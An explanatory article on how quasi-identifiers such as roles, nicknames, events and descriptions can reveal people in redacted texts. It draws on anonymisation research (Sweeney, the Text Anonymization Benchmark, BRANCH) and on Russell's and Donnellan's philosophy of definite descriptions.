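# Quasi-identifiers in text: how nicknames, roles and indirect descriptions reveal people after their names are removed

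## What redaction removes and what it leaves behind

Courts, hospitals, researchers and public agencies redact documents by deleting or covering parts of the text, so that they can share the documents without revealing whom they are about. They mostly remove names, addresses, dates and identity numbers. The remaining text can still describe someone closely enough for a reader to work out the name. Specialists call these clues quasi-identifiers, meaning information that outsiders can know about a person and that helps single that person out when combined with other information.

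Patsakis and Lykousas (2023), in *Man vs the machine*, redact one short sentence in stages:

- "Volodymyr Zelenskyy is the president of Ukraine"
- "NAME is the president of Ukraine"
- "NAME is the president of COUNTRY"

Redacting only the name from a sentence about the president of Ukraine doesn't hide who the person is. Ukraine has one president at a time, so a reader who knows roughly when the sentence dates from can work out the name. If the country is redacted too, Patsakis and Lykousas count 193 possible presidents, one for each United Nations member state. That count is slightly too high, since Japan, Sweden and other monarchies have no president, but well over a hundred people remain.

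The reader still learns that the person is a president after the name is removed. If a later line mentions an acting career or what the president studied, the candidates narrow to a handful, as Patsakis and Lykousas point out. Neither detail is a name, a place or a date. The people who fit all the remaining details form the text's anonymity set, and each detail can shrink it.

### The vocabulary

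An invented hospital letter introduces the other terms: "Ingrid Solheim, passport number 4417720, keeps the lighthouse on a small island. On 3 March she came to us with burns from the ferry fire."

The name and the passport number are direct identifiers, meaning that each identifies one person by itself. Two people can share a name, so only the number is strictly unique, but Patsakis and Lykousas, like nearly everyone else, count names as direct identifiers. The lighthouse and the ferry fire are quasi-identifiers. For *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) had annotators mark the personal information in 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their examples of quasi-identifiers include gender, nationality, employer, personal acquaintances, places a person has visited and the number of a person's criminal convictions.

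A clerk can redact a letter by drawing a black bar over "Ingrid Solheim", or can write PERSON_1 there as a placeholder, a label that replaces the removed expression. Placeholders keep a text readable, and numbering them lets the reader follow one person from sentence to sentence. A poorly chosen label can still identify the person. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of replacing "George Washington" with PATIENT, which hides him, or with PRESIDENT, which may identify him as well as his name did.

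Numbering the labels also has a drawback, because it gathers all the clues about one person under one label. Patsakis and Lykousas reproduce a description of Mick Jagger that was processed with Textwash, an open-source anonymisation tool. Textwash replaced his name, birth date, band and number of children with labels, but the text still describes a singer, actor, film producer and "rock legend", and mentions that another band released a song about his dancing.

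Named-entity recognition (NER) software finds fixed types of expression in a text, mainly dates and the names of people, places and organisations. In the hospital letter, it should find "Ingrid Solheim" and "3 March" but miss the lighthouse.

If the clerk removes the name, the passport number and the date, the letter has been de-identified. De-identification means removing listed kinds of identifier, whether or not anyone can still recognise the patient. Under the privacy rules of the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), hospitals can use a list of 18 kinds. But a reader on the mainland who remembers the ferry fire and knows who keeps the lighthouse can still identify the patient. What that reader knows or can look up beyond the text is background knowledge, and connecting the redacted letter to Ingrid Solheim is re-identification.

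Anonymisation is a more demanding standard. It requires changing the text so that no one can identify the person, directly or indirectly, by means reasonably likely to be used. The clerk might have to replace the lighthouse with "works on the coast" and the ferry fire with "an accident", which would make the letter of little use to anyone studying fires at sea.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can promise anonymisation. Garfinkel and colleagues recommend avoiding the word because people who release data cannot know what other data exist that could be used to re-identify someone. Pilán and colleagues keep the word for a goal that is harder to meet than de-identification. They complain that most benchmarks for privacy software measure only de-identification, and so may overstate how much protection the software gives.

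### Who redacts, and why

People who redact a document usually want to share its content but have no right, or no wish, to reveal the identities of the people in it. Courts publish judgments so that lawyers and the public can see how judges decide cases, but a judgment can include a detailed life story of a plaintiff or witness. Swiss courts, for example, generally remove the names of private parties before publication. Hospitals hold years of doctors' notes that medical researchers would like to read. Psychologists and social scientists share interview transcripts so that colleagues can check or reuse them.

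Pilán and colleagues observe that asking for consent instead of anonymising text is often impractical. The holder of an old collection may have no way to reach the people in it, or there may be too many to ask. European data-protection law also gives holders a reason to anonymise, because successfully anonymised text no longer counts as personal data and they may share it freely.

US government agencies also redact files they release under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request official records. The law lets them withhold material whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of someone's privacy. Garfinkel and colleagues advise agencies to consider their releases together, since a requester can compare this year's file with last year's and learn something the agency meant to withhold from both.

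Companies that train language models on customer records, or send documents to a model that another firm runs, have a similar motive for redacting first. Language models may also help the recipient of a redacted text recover what was removed. Patsakis and Lykousas describe two organisations that share some clients and exchange anonymised texts about them. If one organisation trains a language model on its own files, names included, the model may be able to fill the gaps in its partner's texts, even though the partner followed good practice. The partner cannot inspect the files that make this possible.

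### From tables to texts

The idea of a quasi-identifier comes from official statistics. The statistician Tore Dalenius seems to have introduced it in 1986, in an article on identifying people in anonymous census records. According to *The Role of Quasi-identifiers in k-Anonymity Revisited* (Bettini, Wang and Jajodia, 2006), he meant a set of values in a census record that could re-identify either one person or a group. He worried about groups because their members might collude, presumably by each ruling out their own record.

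In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used summary figures from the 1990 census to estimate that the combination of five-digit postal code, sex and full date of birth was likely to be unique for 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87%. With the town in place of the postal code, the share was 53%, and with the county it was 18%.

Her figures for the voters of Cambridge, Massachusetts, show why so few columns are enough to single people out. Two sexes, five postal codes, 365 birthdays and 100 possible birth years give 365,000 combinations, far more than the city's 54,805 voters. If voters were spread evenly across the combinations, the chance that no one else shared a given voter's combination would be $(1 - 1/365000)^{54804}$, or about 86%. Real voters cluster by age and neighbourhood, which lowers the chance.

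Common values can also form rare combinations. Sweeney prints a table of twelve patients, six Black and six white. Five of the twelve are women, but only one is a white woman. A reader couldn't work that out from the separate totals for race and sex.

Sweeney had already shown that a match could reveal a person's medical record. *De-Identification of Personal Information* (Garfinkel, 2015) recounts that in the 1990s Massachusetts was giving researchers the hospital insurance records of state employees, without names but with birth date, postal code and sex. Sweeney, then a graduate student, knew that Governor William Weld had recently been in hospital. She bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars, looked up those three details for him and used them to find his record.

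Weld's case was easier than most because newspapers had reported the governor's hospital stay, which made it possible to confirm the match, and few patients get such coverage. Garfinkel, citing a critique by Daniel Barth-Jones of Columbia University, notes that only 55% of the people of Cambridge had registered to vote. The voter list therefore could not expose the other 45% or rule out an unregistered resident with Weld's birth date.

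Sweeney's 87% figure has long been cited, but it is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the count and got 61% for the 1990 census, which Sweeney had used, and 63% for the 2000 census. He could not explain the gap because he lacked details of her data and methods. He suspected the 1990 data, because the full count could not be queried by postal code and the smaller sample grouped ages in five-year bands. The two studies are much closer at county level, 18% against 14.8%. The 63% figure is the better one to quote because Golle set out his method so that others could replicate it, though it assumes that births are spread evenly over the year.

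Golle also found that when he kept the postal code and sex but reduced the birth date to month and year, the share of people who were unique fell from 63.3% to 4.2%. With the year alone, it was 0.2%. In a table, removing a little detail from one column can add a lot of protection, and the data holder can calculate how much before releasing anything.

That calculation depends on the columns. The holder of a table can check which columns contain values outsiders could know, then count how many people share each combination of those values. If some groups are too small, the holder replaces exact values with broader ones until every combination of quasi-identifiers matches at least *k* records. Sweeney developed this standard, called k-anonymity. Bettini and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about which columns count as quasi-identifiers, and they concede that it is very difficult,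 perhaps impossible, to know all the information outsiders have. Still, a table has a limited number of columns, and its holder can examine them all.

Unlike a table, a text has no fixed columns, so no one can list its possible quasi-identifiers in advance. Ingrid Solheim's letter mentions a lighthouse and a ferry fire; the next patient's might mention a stammer, a brother's bankruptcy and a prize for growing leeks. Pilán and colleagues describe the possible types of quasi-identifier as unbounded, and they name physical appearance, profession and political opinions among the details that tools built around fixed categories miss. The risk is also hard to measure. Golle's method can quantify the risk of printing a birth date, but for most of what a text contains, the size of the anonymity set is unknown, because no census counts groups such as lighthouse keepers who have survived a ferry fire.

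A fixed list can also remove too much. De-identification software masks every date and place, whether or not it helps identify the person. Pilán and colleagues found that a substantial proportion of these expressions could have stayed in the court cases with no noticeable effect on the risk of re-identification.

Medical text illustrates the limits of removing only the identifiers on a list. Garfinkel reports a test in which software from the US National Library of Medicine removed 99.2% of the identifiers on the HIPAA list from clinical reports. Its developers judged that the few left over posed no significant threat to patients. But neither this program nor the others Garfinkel reviewed tried to remove anything beyond the list. He also discusses the reports of harmful drug reactions that US and Canadian rules require. Journalists and researchers have identified people in some of these reports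 by comparing the deaths described with news stories and death registers.

### The person described and the person writing

A text can expose its author as well as the people it is about. Writers differ in their vocabulary, phrasing and punctuation, and software can compare these habits across documents. Pilán and colleagues treat this as a separate problem with separate remedies, since methods for hiding an author change a text's style, for instance by disturbing the pattern of word choice, while protecting the people in a text depends on its content. One remedy does little for the other problem. If a clerk rewrote the hospital letter to remove every trace of the doctor's style, the letter could still identify Ingrid Solheim by her job as the lighthouse keeper.

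Quasi-identifiers are part of a text's content, and they can also reveal authors who describe themselves. If a woman tells an interviewer that she is the only vet in her valley, readers can use that description to search for her, however she phrases it. The same is true of a man who mentions on an anonymous forum that he has triplets and drives the school bus. A neighbour could recognise either of them even if they had never published anything else.

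## What makes a detail a quasi-identifier

A detail is a quasi-identifier if it is true of few people, an outsider could know it or find it, and the outsider can tie it to the person the text describes. For example, a woman is easy to find if her interview makes it clear that she is the only vet in her valley. Nobody else there fits the description, and her neighbours all know who the vet is. The description would be much less identifying if any of these facts changed, for instance if the valley had forty vets or readers could not tell whether the vet was the speaker or her sister.

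The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives nearly the same conditions in its guidance on de-identifying health records. Putting a name to a record requires a record that differs from the others, a second source that lists the same details with names, such as a voter register, and a way to match the two. HHS describes a patient whose age, sex and postal code are unique in a hospital's table but who is too young to vote, so the voter register can't reveal who the patient is.

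Few quasi-identifiers single someone out on their own. Many people are nurses, for example, but mentioning the job in a text narrows a group that other details have already made small. A detail is also more useful for identifying someone if it is stable. HHS treats a blood glucose reading as low-risk partly because the patient's next reading will differ, whereas a birth date stays the same in every source that has it.

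Each row in a table shows which person its details describe, but readers of a text have to work this out from grammar and context, and many details describe someone other than the text's subject. If a text about a patient mentions that the surgeon once rowed in the Olympics, readers can identify the surgeon almost at once, but they can identify the patient only if they can find out whom that surgeon operated on.

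### Birth years, shopping trips and pronouns

A birth year is easy to find out and never changes, but it is a weak clue because so many people share it. HHS cites an estimate that even birth year, sex and the first three digits of the postal code together single out only about 0.04% of US residents. The exception is extreme old age. Under the HIPAA list, hospitals may keep the year of a date but must group everyone over 89 as "90 or older", presumably because a county may have only one resident aged 108.

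Relatives, an employer or a neighbour who saw the ambulance may know the date of someone's hospital admission. The date also does a lot to narrow down who the patient could be, since a small hospital may admit only a dozen people a day. Pilán and colleagues told the annotators of their benchmark to assume that outsiders could know such a date, but not the exact time of a trip to the grocery shop. That time might be unique to one customer, but normally nobody else remembers it, so a reader who finds it in a text has nothing to compare it with.

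A bank with card records is an exception, and hospital staff are in a similar position. In *Beyond De-Identification*, Baroud, Raithel and colleagues (2025) marked 6,199 indirect identifiers in 100 hospital discharge summaries. Almost 65% of these were ages or expressions of time, including the times of laboratory values. A laboratory time is as useless to a stranger as the time of the shopping trip, but a nurse on the ward can look it up. The researchers designed their categories with medical staff, acquaintances and relatives in mind. Whether a detail is a quasi-identifier depends on the reader, so anyone who labels details has to decide which readers to guard against.

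A diagnosis that a patient has told nobody about is hard to use to identify them, even if it is very rare, because an outsider can't search for something that only the patient and the doctor know. HHS makes a similar point about laboratory results, which can be highly distinctive but seldom appear beside a name outside health care. The diagnosis becomes a quasi-identifier if the patient later mentions it on a forum or begins to show symptoms.

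On its own, "he" or "she" rules out only about half the population, even though outsiders usually know a person's gender and the grammar links the pronoun to that person. Pilán and colleagues count gender as a quasi-identifier, but they told annotators to leave pronouns alone because pronouns reveal little beyond gender. That is reasonable for most texts, but less so when the rest of the description fits mostly one sex. If one midwife in 200 is a man, "he" in a letter about a midwife rules out 199 of every 200 candidates.

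### Confidential attributes

Whether a detail identifies someone doesn't depend on whether it could harm them. The lighthouse identifies Ingrid Solheim without embarrassing her, whereas a patient could lose a job over a secret diagnosis that wouldn't help anyone work out who the patient is. Pilán and colleagues therefore had their annotators label confidential attributes separately. They used the types in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law: religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions and trade-union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, and health. Only 3.4% of the expressions in the benchmark belonged to any of these types. Health was the most frequent, and included anorexia and a speech impediment.

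Some details are both confidential and identifying. Ethnicity is on the confidential list, but Pilán and colleagues also give it as an example of a fixed trait that outsiders can know. A speech impediment is health information, but anyone who has talked to the person knows about it.

Records can also reveal a confidential attribute without revealing the person's name. *Evaluating the risk of sharing a de-identified text*, guidance from NAV, the Norwegian labour and welfare administration, gives the example of 1,000 patient records, five of which belong to 36-year-olds who all have the same heart condition. Anyone who knows that a 36-year-old friend is in the collection can tell that the friend has the condition, without knowing which of the five records is the friend's. Specialists call this attribute disclosure, as opposed to identity disclosure, where someone finds out whose record it is.

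Masking quasi-identifiers protects against identity disclosure, which was the benchmark's aim. Preventing attribute disclosure as well often means rewriting large parts of a text, as NAV points out.

### Marking quasi-identifiers in court judgments

Pilán and colleagues made the first large public collection of texts in which people had marked quasi-identifiers of every kind. They chose judgments of the European Court of Human Rights because these contain detailed life stories, mostly of people who are not famous, and because the court publishes them with the names in place. Twelve law students at the University of Oslo spent about 800 hours marking the judgments, an average of 22 minutes each. For each judgment, the students received the name of one person to protect. They marked only the introduction and the statement of facts, which contain most of the personal information.

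The students first marked every expression that contained personal information, risky or not, and assigned it to one of eight categories. Software had already marked the more obvious expressions, but the students added or corrected about 24% of the final total. They then decided whether each expression was a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier that needed masking, or safe to leave.

To decide this, they judged whether a motivated outsider could learn the detail, and they treated anything on the web as known. Pilán and colleagues made an exception for the court judgments themselves. The originals are on the court's website, so a search for a few phrases would lead straight to the name. Without the exception, virtually every word would have counted as a quasi-identifier.

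The benchmark has 155,006 marked expressions, counting repeats. The students labelled 4.4% of them as direct identifiers and 63.4% as quasi-identifiers, and left the remaining 32% readable.

| Category | What it covers | Mentions | Quasi-identifiers | Left readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and times | dates, clock times, durations | 53,668 | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| Organisations | companies, schools, prisons, public bodies | 40,695 | 31.6% | 68.3% |
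| People | names, nicknames, initials | 24,322 | 65.1% | 17.7% |
| Places | towns, countries, addresses | 9,982 | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| Demographic attributes | jobs, education, ethnicity, appearance, diagnoses | 8,683 | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Other | events, products, any other personal information | 7,044 | 48.8% | 50.8% |
| Codes | case numbers, passport numbers, licence plates | 6,471 | 55.0% | 6.6% |
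| Quantities | sums of money, percentages | 4,141 | 81.4% | 18.6% |

The small remainder in each row consists of direct identifiers, nearly all names and codes. Many names count as quasi-identifiers because they belong to someone other than the person being protected. For example, the name of an applicant's wife may reveal who he is.

Nearly half of the quasi-identifiers in the court judgments are dates and times. Demographic attributes, which include jobs and physical appearance, make up only about 4%. These proportions reflect how judgments are written and are a poor guide to the risk of identification. A judgment may contain forty dates and mention the applicant's profession only once, yet the profession may do more to identify him than all the dates. Baroud and colleagues make the same point about hospital notes, where social circumstances and habits are rarely mentioned but may carry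 a high risk.

In the guidelines, Pilán and colleagues told the students to expect that most expressions would be safe to leave, but the students masked two thirds of them. The students may have been more cautious than planned, or the judgments may have contained more identifying material than expected.

### Dr Royce Darnell

One of the judgments concerns Dr Royce Darnell. Its opening gives his birth year, 1929, and states that he has been unemployed since the Trent Regional Health Authority dismissed him as "consultant microbiologist and Director of the Public Health Laboratory in Derby". An annotator marked his name as a direct identifier and masked five expressions as quasi-identifiers: the birth year, the health authority, the specialism, the laboratory and the town. The annotator left "Director" unmasked. The masked text describes a man who lost his job as a director and whose legal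 proceedings over the dismissal took a long time.

"Director of the Public Health Laboratory in Derby" identifies Darnell as surely as his name does, because a laboratory normally has one director at a time, and colleagues and local newspapers would know who that was. The title therefore had to be separated from the laboratory and the town. "Director" alone doesn't identify him, because thousands of organisations have one. His birth year is much less identifying than the full job title, since hundreds of thousands of people in Britain shared it, and it would mainly help a reader confirm a guess.

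The annotator could instead have masked "Director" and kept "Public Health Laboratory", with the town still hidden. The text would then describe a dismissed employee of some public health laboratory. That might hide Darnell about as well, and a researcher studying how health services treat their scientists would learn more from it.

### Why annotators disagree

The students often disagreed. When several of them worked on the same judgment, they agreed on whether an expression was a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier or safe to leave in 67% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46 for exactly matching expressions, compared with 0.67 for the choice among the eight categories.

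Pilán and colleagues counted 4,299 cases where students marked the same expression but disagreed about how to classify it. In 94% of them, the students disagreed about whether the expression was a quasi-identifier or safe to leave in, so very few involved direct identifiers. Organisations and dates made up about half of that 94%. Regional courts were especially hard to classify, because the name of the court that dealt with a case is a clue to where the applicant lives.

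Pilán and colleagues reply that annotators can disagree without anyone being wrong, because a text can be masked in several equally valid ways. They therefore kept each student's version instead of merging them into a single correct answer. Their argument can account for some of the disagreement, because quasi-identifiers work in combination and annotators can break a combination by masking different details.

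But two good maskings can have the same kappa as one good masking and one careless one. The students also differed in how much they masked, with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points around an average of 68%, which suggests that some were more cautious than others. It is better to check whether the masked text hides the person. The students did some of this checking by reviewing each other's work in pairs and searching the web when in doubt, but the reviews covered only 43% of the annotated versions.

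Agreement was just as low for Wikipedia biographies as for court judgments. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 553 biographies, 22 of which had two annotators. Kappa for the masking decision was 0.44, and the proportions were close to those in the judgments, with 14% direct identifiers, 56% quasi-identifiers and 30% left readable. Much the same research group produced both collections with very similar guidelines, so the guidelines may partly explain the low agreement.

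Annotators agree more when they only have to sort details by type. The two annotators of the hospital summaries did not decide whether each detail needed masking. Baroud and colleagues report an overlap score of 0.87 out of 1 for them, though that score is not comparable with kappa. *MultiGraSCCo* (Baroud, Otto and colleagues, 2026) expanded the same scheme from nine categories to 13 for 63 German clinical texts. Agreement was 0.85 for expressions of time but 0.33 for socio-economic and criminal history. The texts contained only 14 examples of such history, so the exact figure means little. Still, recognising a time of day is easier than deciding which remarks about someone's life to mark.

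### Counting the people who fit

Counting the people who fit a combination of details shows how much it reveals. Suppose a reader starts with $N$ candidates and only $n$ still fit after the reader learns a detail. Those $n$ people are the anonymity set, and its size is usually called $k$.

The k-anonymity standard for tables makes little sense for a single text, which is like a table with one row. A more useful measure, called k-map, counts the people in the wider population who match the details. In his doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Damien Desfontaines imagines a survey of the sexual behaviour of 40 volunteers, in which postal code and age are the details most likely to help an outsider identify someone. One volunteer is 79 and lives in Eden, Arizona, where about 20 people share the postal code. Another is 42 and lives in a part of Chicago with more than 100,000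 residents. Both are unique among the 40. In the country as a whole, the volunteer from Eden is probably still unique, while more than 1,000 people probably match the one from Chicago.

How identifying a detail is depends on the population being searched. If the organisers had advertised the survey in one online community, Desfontaines notes, a reader could search only its members instead of the whole country. NAV warns that some adversaries already have a list of suspects. If a manager knows that one of thirty employees wrote an anonymous complaint, a birth year and a pronoun may be enough to identify the writer.

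Anonymity sets range from one person to billions, so it is convenient to measure details in bits. A detail that reduces $N$ candidates to $n$ supplies

$$\log_2\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)$$

bits of information. Halving the candidates takes one bit, and a detail that is true of one person in eight supplies three. The "he" in the letter about a midwife supplies more than seven bits, where an ordinary "he" supplies about one.

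Singling out one of the world's 8.2 billion people takes $\log_2(8.2 \times 10^9)$, or about 33 bits of information. "President of a country" leaves at most 193 candidates, so it supplies about 25 of the 33 bits. If six of the 193 had once been actors, "former actor" would supply another 5.

Most people's jobs reveal far less than a president's, but a few ordinary details can add up to the same result. Imagine a redacted statement from a region with 400,000 residents. Its author is a nurse, like one resident in 100, has twins, like one in 50, and took part in a charity swim, like one in 80. If these traits are independent of one another, the expected number of residents who have all three is

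$$400{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{80} = 1.$$

The job narrows 400,000 people to 4,000, the twins narrow those to 80, and the swim leaves one. The three details supply 6.6, 5.6 and 6.3 bits, which add up before rounding to the 18.6 needed to single out one person in 400,000. A clerk could have removed every name, place and date from the statement and still left all three details in.

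Even when the expected number of matches is one, other people may fit the description. The author certainly fits, and each of the other 399,999 residents has a one in 400,000 chance of fitting, so on average about one other person does too. The chance that nobody else fits is $(1 - 1/400000)^{399999}$, or about 37%. A reader who came across one nurse who fitted, and looked no further, would be right about 63% of the time. That is enough to start a rumour, though it isn't proof, and one more detail would probably identify the author.

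### When details go together

Multiplication is correct only if the traits are independent, and often they aren't. If the event had been a hospital strike instead of a charity swim, the same number of residents might have taken part (5,000, or one in 80), but they might have included half of the region's 4,000 nurses. If nurses with twins were as likely to strike as other nurses, 40 people would fit the description, while multiplication gives one. Learning that someone took part in the strike would supply 6.3 bits about a resident chosen at random, but only one bit about someone already known to be a nurse.

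Multiplying the overall shares exaggerates the risk when traits tend to occur together, but understates it when they rarely do. Suppose the event was a week-long sailing race, and parents of twins so rarely had time for it that only one in 800 took part. The expected number of participants among the 80 nurses with twins is now 0.1, and the chance that nobody else fits the description rises to about 90%.

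The correct calculation takes each share among the people who already fit:

$$k = N \times P(\text{nurse}) \times P(\text{twins} \mid \text{nurse}) \times P(\text{event} \mid \text{nurse, twins}).$$

The vertical bar means "given that the person is". The formula is simple, but it needs data that may not be available. For example, no statistical office publishes what share of nurses with twins went on strike.

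### Whether anyone can calculate *k* for a text

In *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text*, Evert (2025), who works on software for anonymising German court verdicts, argues that nobody can compute $k$ for free text. Researchers who study databases can compute it by assuming that they know the full data and everything an adversary knows. With free text, she says, nobody can easily quantify background knowledge, and quasi-identifiers have no fixed form that software could recognise. In her invented example, a retired scientist crashes a silver DeLorean through a garden fence. The make of car is irrelevant to the case, but anyone who saw the crash would remember it, and the court cannot know how many people saw it.

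We don't know exactly how many people fit a description, or how much of it a particular reader knows. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) introduces BRANCH, a method that estimates the number of people who fit, so that people can check how identifiable a post is before they publish it. A language model selects the personal details, orders them to suit the available statistics, and decides which depend on which. It turns each detail into a question, such as what percentage of a town's technology workers are mothers, and answers it from what it learned in training. Multiplying the population size by these answers gives the estimate of $k$, the number of people who fit.

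BRANCH is meant to avoid mistakes like the one about the strike. In one example, a woman writes that she is autistic and has social anxiety. A model that reasoned step by step without BRANCH used the general rate of social anxiety, 10%, although Zheng and colleagues put the rate among autistic people at 50%. The model therefore counted the anxiety as 3.3 bits of information instead of one.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on Reddit posts and chatbot conversations for which annotators had worked out $k$ from published statistics. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, BRANCH came within a factor of five of the annotators' figure 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the same model with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This standard is generous, since any estimate from 20 to 500 counts as correct if the true $k$ is 100.

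An estimate that is far too high is dangerous because it reassures people who are at risk. BRANCH produced such estimates in 12% of cases and the ordinary methods in 28%, with one ordinary method putting $k$ at 2.5 million when it was 1. The annotators' own figures seem fairly reliable, since they were off by 22% on average when they used the same procedure on 100 groups of recorded size.

Zheng and colleagues explain that $k = 1$ means someone could identify the writer of a post if they knew about the event in it and knew a person of the right age, gender and place. A friend might manage this, but most strangers could not, because few of these details are in any public database. BRANCH therefore doesn't answer Evert's objection. It assumes a reader who can check every detail it counts, which is sensible for warning someone who is about to post, but a court can't use it to estimate how likely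 it is that anyone will recognise a plaintiff.

In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) used a less resource-intensive version of BRANCH to tune software that rewrites a user's question before sending it to a chatbot on another company's server. Rewrites with a larger $k$ scored higher. They measured $k$ on a logarithmic scale so that the difference between 1,000 and 100,000 people still counted in a population of 400 million. Tuning hardly changed the $k$ scores, and five of the six models had started at around 94 to 96 out of 100. Li and colleagues suspect that many rewritten questions contained either no personal details or only details without public statistics. In both cases, the estimate defaults to the full 400 million.

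They concede that they have not calibrated their estimates against real population figures. They also say that assuming independence often makes $k$ too low, which they accept as an error on the safe side. That is true for the nurse who went on strike, but for the nurse in the sailing race the assumption makes $k$ too high. The default value is a more serious weakness. If a text's only clues are details with no available statistics, such as the ferry fire or the DeLorean, the method can put $k$ at 400 million even though a neighbour would recognise the person at once.

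## Nicknames, roles, relations and events as pointers to one person

A neighbour who reads about the crashed DeLorean knows at once who is meant, without counting how many people fit the description. Some phrases, such as "the keeper of the island's lighthouse", identify a person because only one person fits them. A nickname can identify someone without describing them, but only to readers who know whose it is. Redactors need to know the difference because descriptions and nicknames identify people to different readers.

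### Descriptions that only one person fits

Bertrand Russell published the classic analysis of phrases like "the lighthouse keeper" in 1905. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) explains, he held that "the F is G" combines three claims: something is F, at most one thing is F, and whatever is F is also G. In logical notation:

$$\exists x\,(Fx \wedge \forall y\,(Fy \rightarrow x = y) \wedge Gx)$$

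On Russell's account, "the lighthouse keeper has burns" is true if there is exactly one lighthouse keeper and that person has burns. The word "the" therefore requires an anonymity set of one ($k = 1$).

A reader may be unable to name a person even when a description fits only that person. Russell distinguished between things we know directly and things we know only by description. An encyclopedia's example of the second kind is the tallest man in Iowa. Barring a tie, exactly one man fits that description, but no public register lists Iowans by height.

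Most everyday descriptions don't meet Russell's condition. Someone who says "the table is covered with books" doesn't mean that the world contains only one table. Philosophers call such descriptions incomplete, and one common explanation is that the listener silently adds a place, as in "the table over there". "The only vet" is incomplete in the same way. It fits one woman if the reader knows the name of the valley, but 200 people if the reader knows only the country and 200 of its valleys have a single vet each.

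The place needed to identify someone from a role is often given elsewhere in the document. A clerk may delete the valley's name from every line of an interview but forget that it appears in the collection's title, or that the researchers say in their introduction where they worked. Readers who know the valley can identify "the vet" as easily as they can identify "the table" in the room they are sitting in.

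### Offices and records

An office that one person holds at a time, such as "the president of Ukraine", identifies that person only if the reader knows the date as well as the place. *Textwash* (Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes, 2022) gives the example of "the current president of the United States". The phrase referred to Joe Biden when the paper was written in August 2022, but in a text from 2026 it refers to someone else.

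To identify "the minister", a reader needs to know the country and department as well as the date. Suppose a witness states that "the health minister rang the ward twice that night", and twelve people have held the post in the past thirty years. Deleting the date leaves twelve candidates, but if the witness also mentions that everyone on the ward was wearing a mask because of the pandemic, perhaps two remain.

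Offices identify people well because institutions publish who holds them. The names of harbour masters and head teachers, for example, appear on websites and in local newspapers. A title is much less likely to identify someone if many people hold it at once, like "judge of the regional court", or if no outsider knows who holds it, like "fire warden for the third floor".

The title of an office can be hard to label because it can refer to a job, an institution or a person. The law students who marked court judgments for Pilán and colleagues found "Ombudsman" particularly difficult, since it could be a demographic attribute, an organisation or a person depending on the context.

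Words such as "first", "only" and "youngest" mean that a description fits at most one person, which is Russell's uniqueness condition. "The first woman to captain the ferry" will fit the same woman in fifty years, so a reader doesn't need to know when someone wrote the phrase. "The youngest member of the council" does need a date, because a younger member may join after the next election. Newspapers tend to report firsts and records, so a reader can often find the name with a single search.

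Words like "first" and "youngest" mean little without a comparison group. "The first in my family to go to university" fits millions of people, since every family can have its own first. "The youngest of the twelve people we interviewed" fits only one person, but a stranger can't tell who it is unless the researchers also published the ages and some other details.

### Works, events and false descriptions

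Authorship is one of the easiest descriptions to turn into a name, because library catalogues list works with their authors. Encyclopedias typically say that Aristotle studied under Plato, taught Alexander the Great and wrote the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The book alone would identify him. An interviewee who mentions "my history of lighthouse paint" is nearly as easy to identify if only one such book exists, even without the exact title. Authorship reveals less when a scientific paper has 300 authors, and it reveals nothing to a stranger when the work is an unpublished diary.

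How many people a reported event could point to depends largely on the person's part in it. If the ferry in Ingrid Solheim's hospital letter had 140 passengers, "a passenger on the ferry" leaves 140 candidates, while "the captain" leaves one, whom the newspapers probably named. Kleinberg and colleagues mention an actor who appeared in the last film of a famous series. That description fits the whole cast, and it may fit a different cast once the studio makes another film.

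A lawsuit can also point to one person. One of the sample judgments that Pilán and colleagues print concerns Harry Shindler, who had retired from Britain to Italy. The masked version hides his name, his birth year and where he lives, but it still shows that he left the United Kingdom on retirement and complained to the court that he had lost his right to vote there because he lived abroad. A reader who remembers news reports about the case may be able to identify him from those details alone.

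Russell's analysis covers descriptions that are true of the person, but readers can also recognise someone from a false description. Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and definite descriptions*, distinguished two uses of a description. In the attributive use, a detective who finds Smith's mutilated body and exclaims that "the murderer of Smith is insane" means whoever did it, without knowing who that is. In the referential use, a spectator at the trial says the same sentence after watching the accused man, Jones, behave strangely. Everyone nearby understands that the spectator means Jones, even if Jones is innocent. University of Washington teaching notes on the article point out that this works even if nobody murdered Smith.

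*Keith Donnellan*, an introduction to Donnellan's work, retells another of his examples. At a party where nearly everyone is drinking beer, a guest asks a friend who the man drinking a martini is. The friend can still answer, even though the man's martini glass contains water.

The philosopher Saul Kripke replied in 1977 that none of this refutes Russell. In his view, the sentence about Smith's murderer keeps its literal meaning, and the spectator conveys more than the words mean. The same happens with names, as when someone sees Johnson raking leaves in the distance, mistakes him for Jones and remarks that Jones is working hard. Kripke and Donnellan disagree about what the words mean, but on either view the listener thinks of the right man, which is all re-identification requires.

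Counting the people who fit a description can miss the risk when the description is false. Suppose the islanders believe that Ingrid Solheim started the ferry fire, although the inquiry blamed faulty wiring. Nobody fits "the woman who started the ferry fire", so a correct count gives $k = 0$, yet everyone on the island would know who was meant. A clerk judging what a phrase will reveal has to consider what readers believe as well as what is true.

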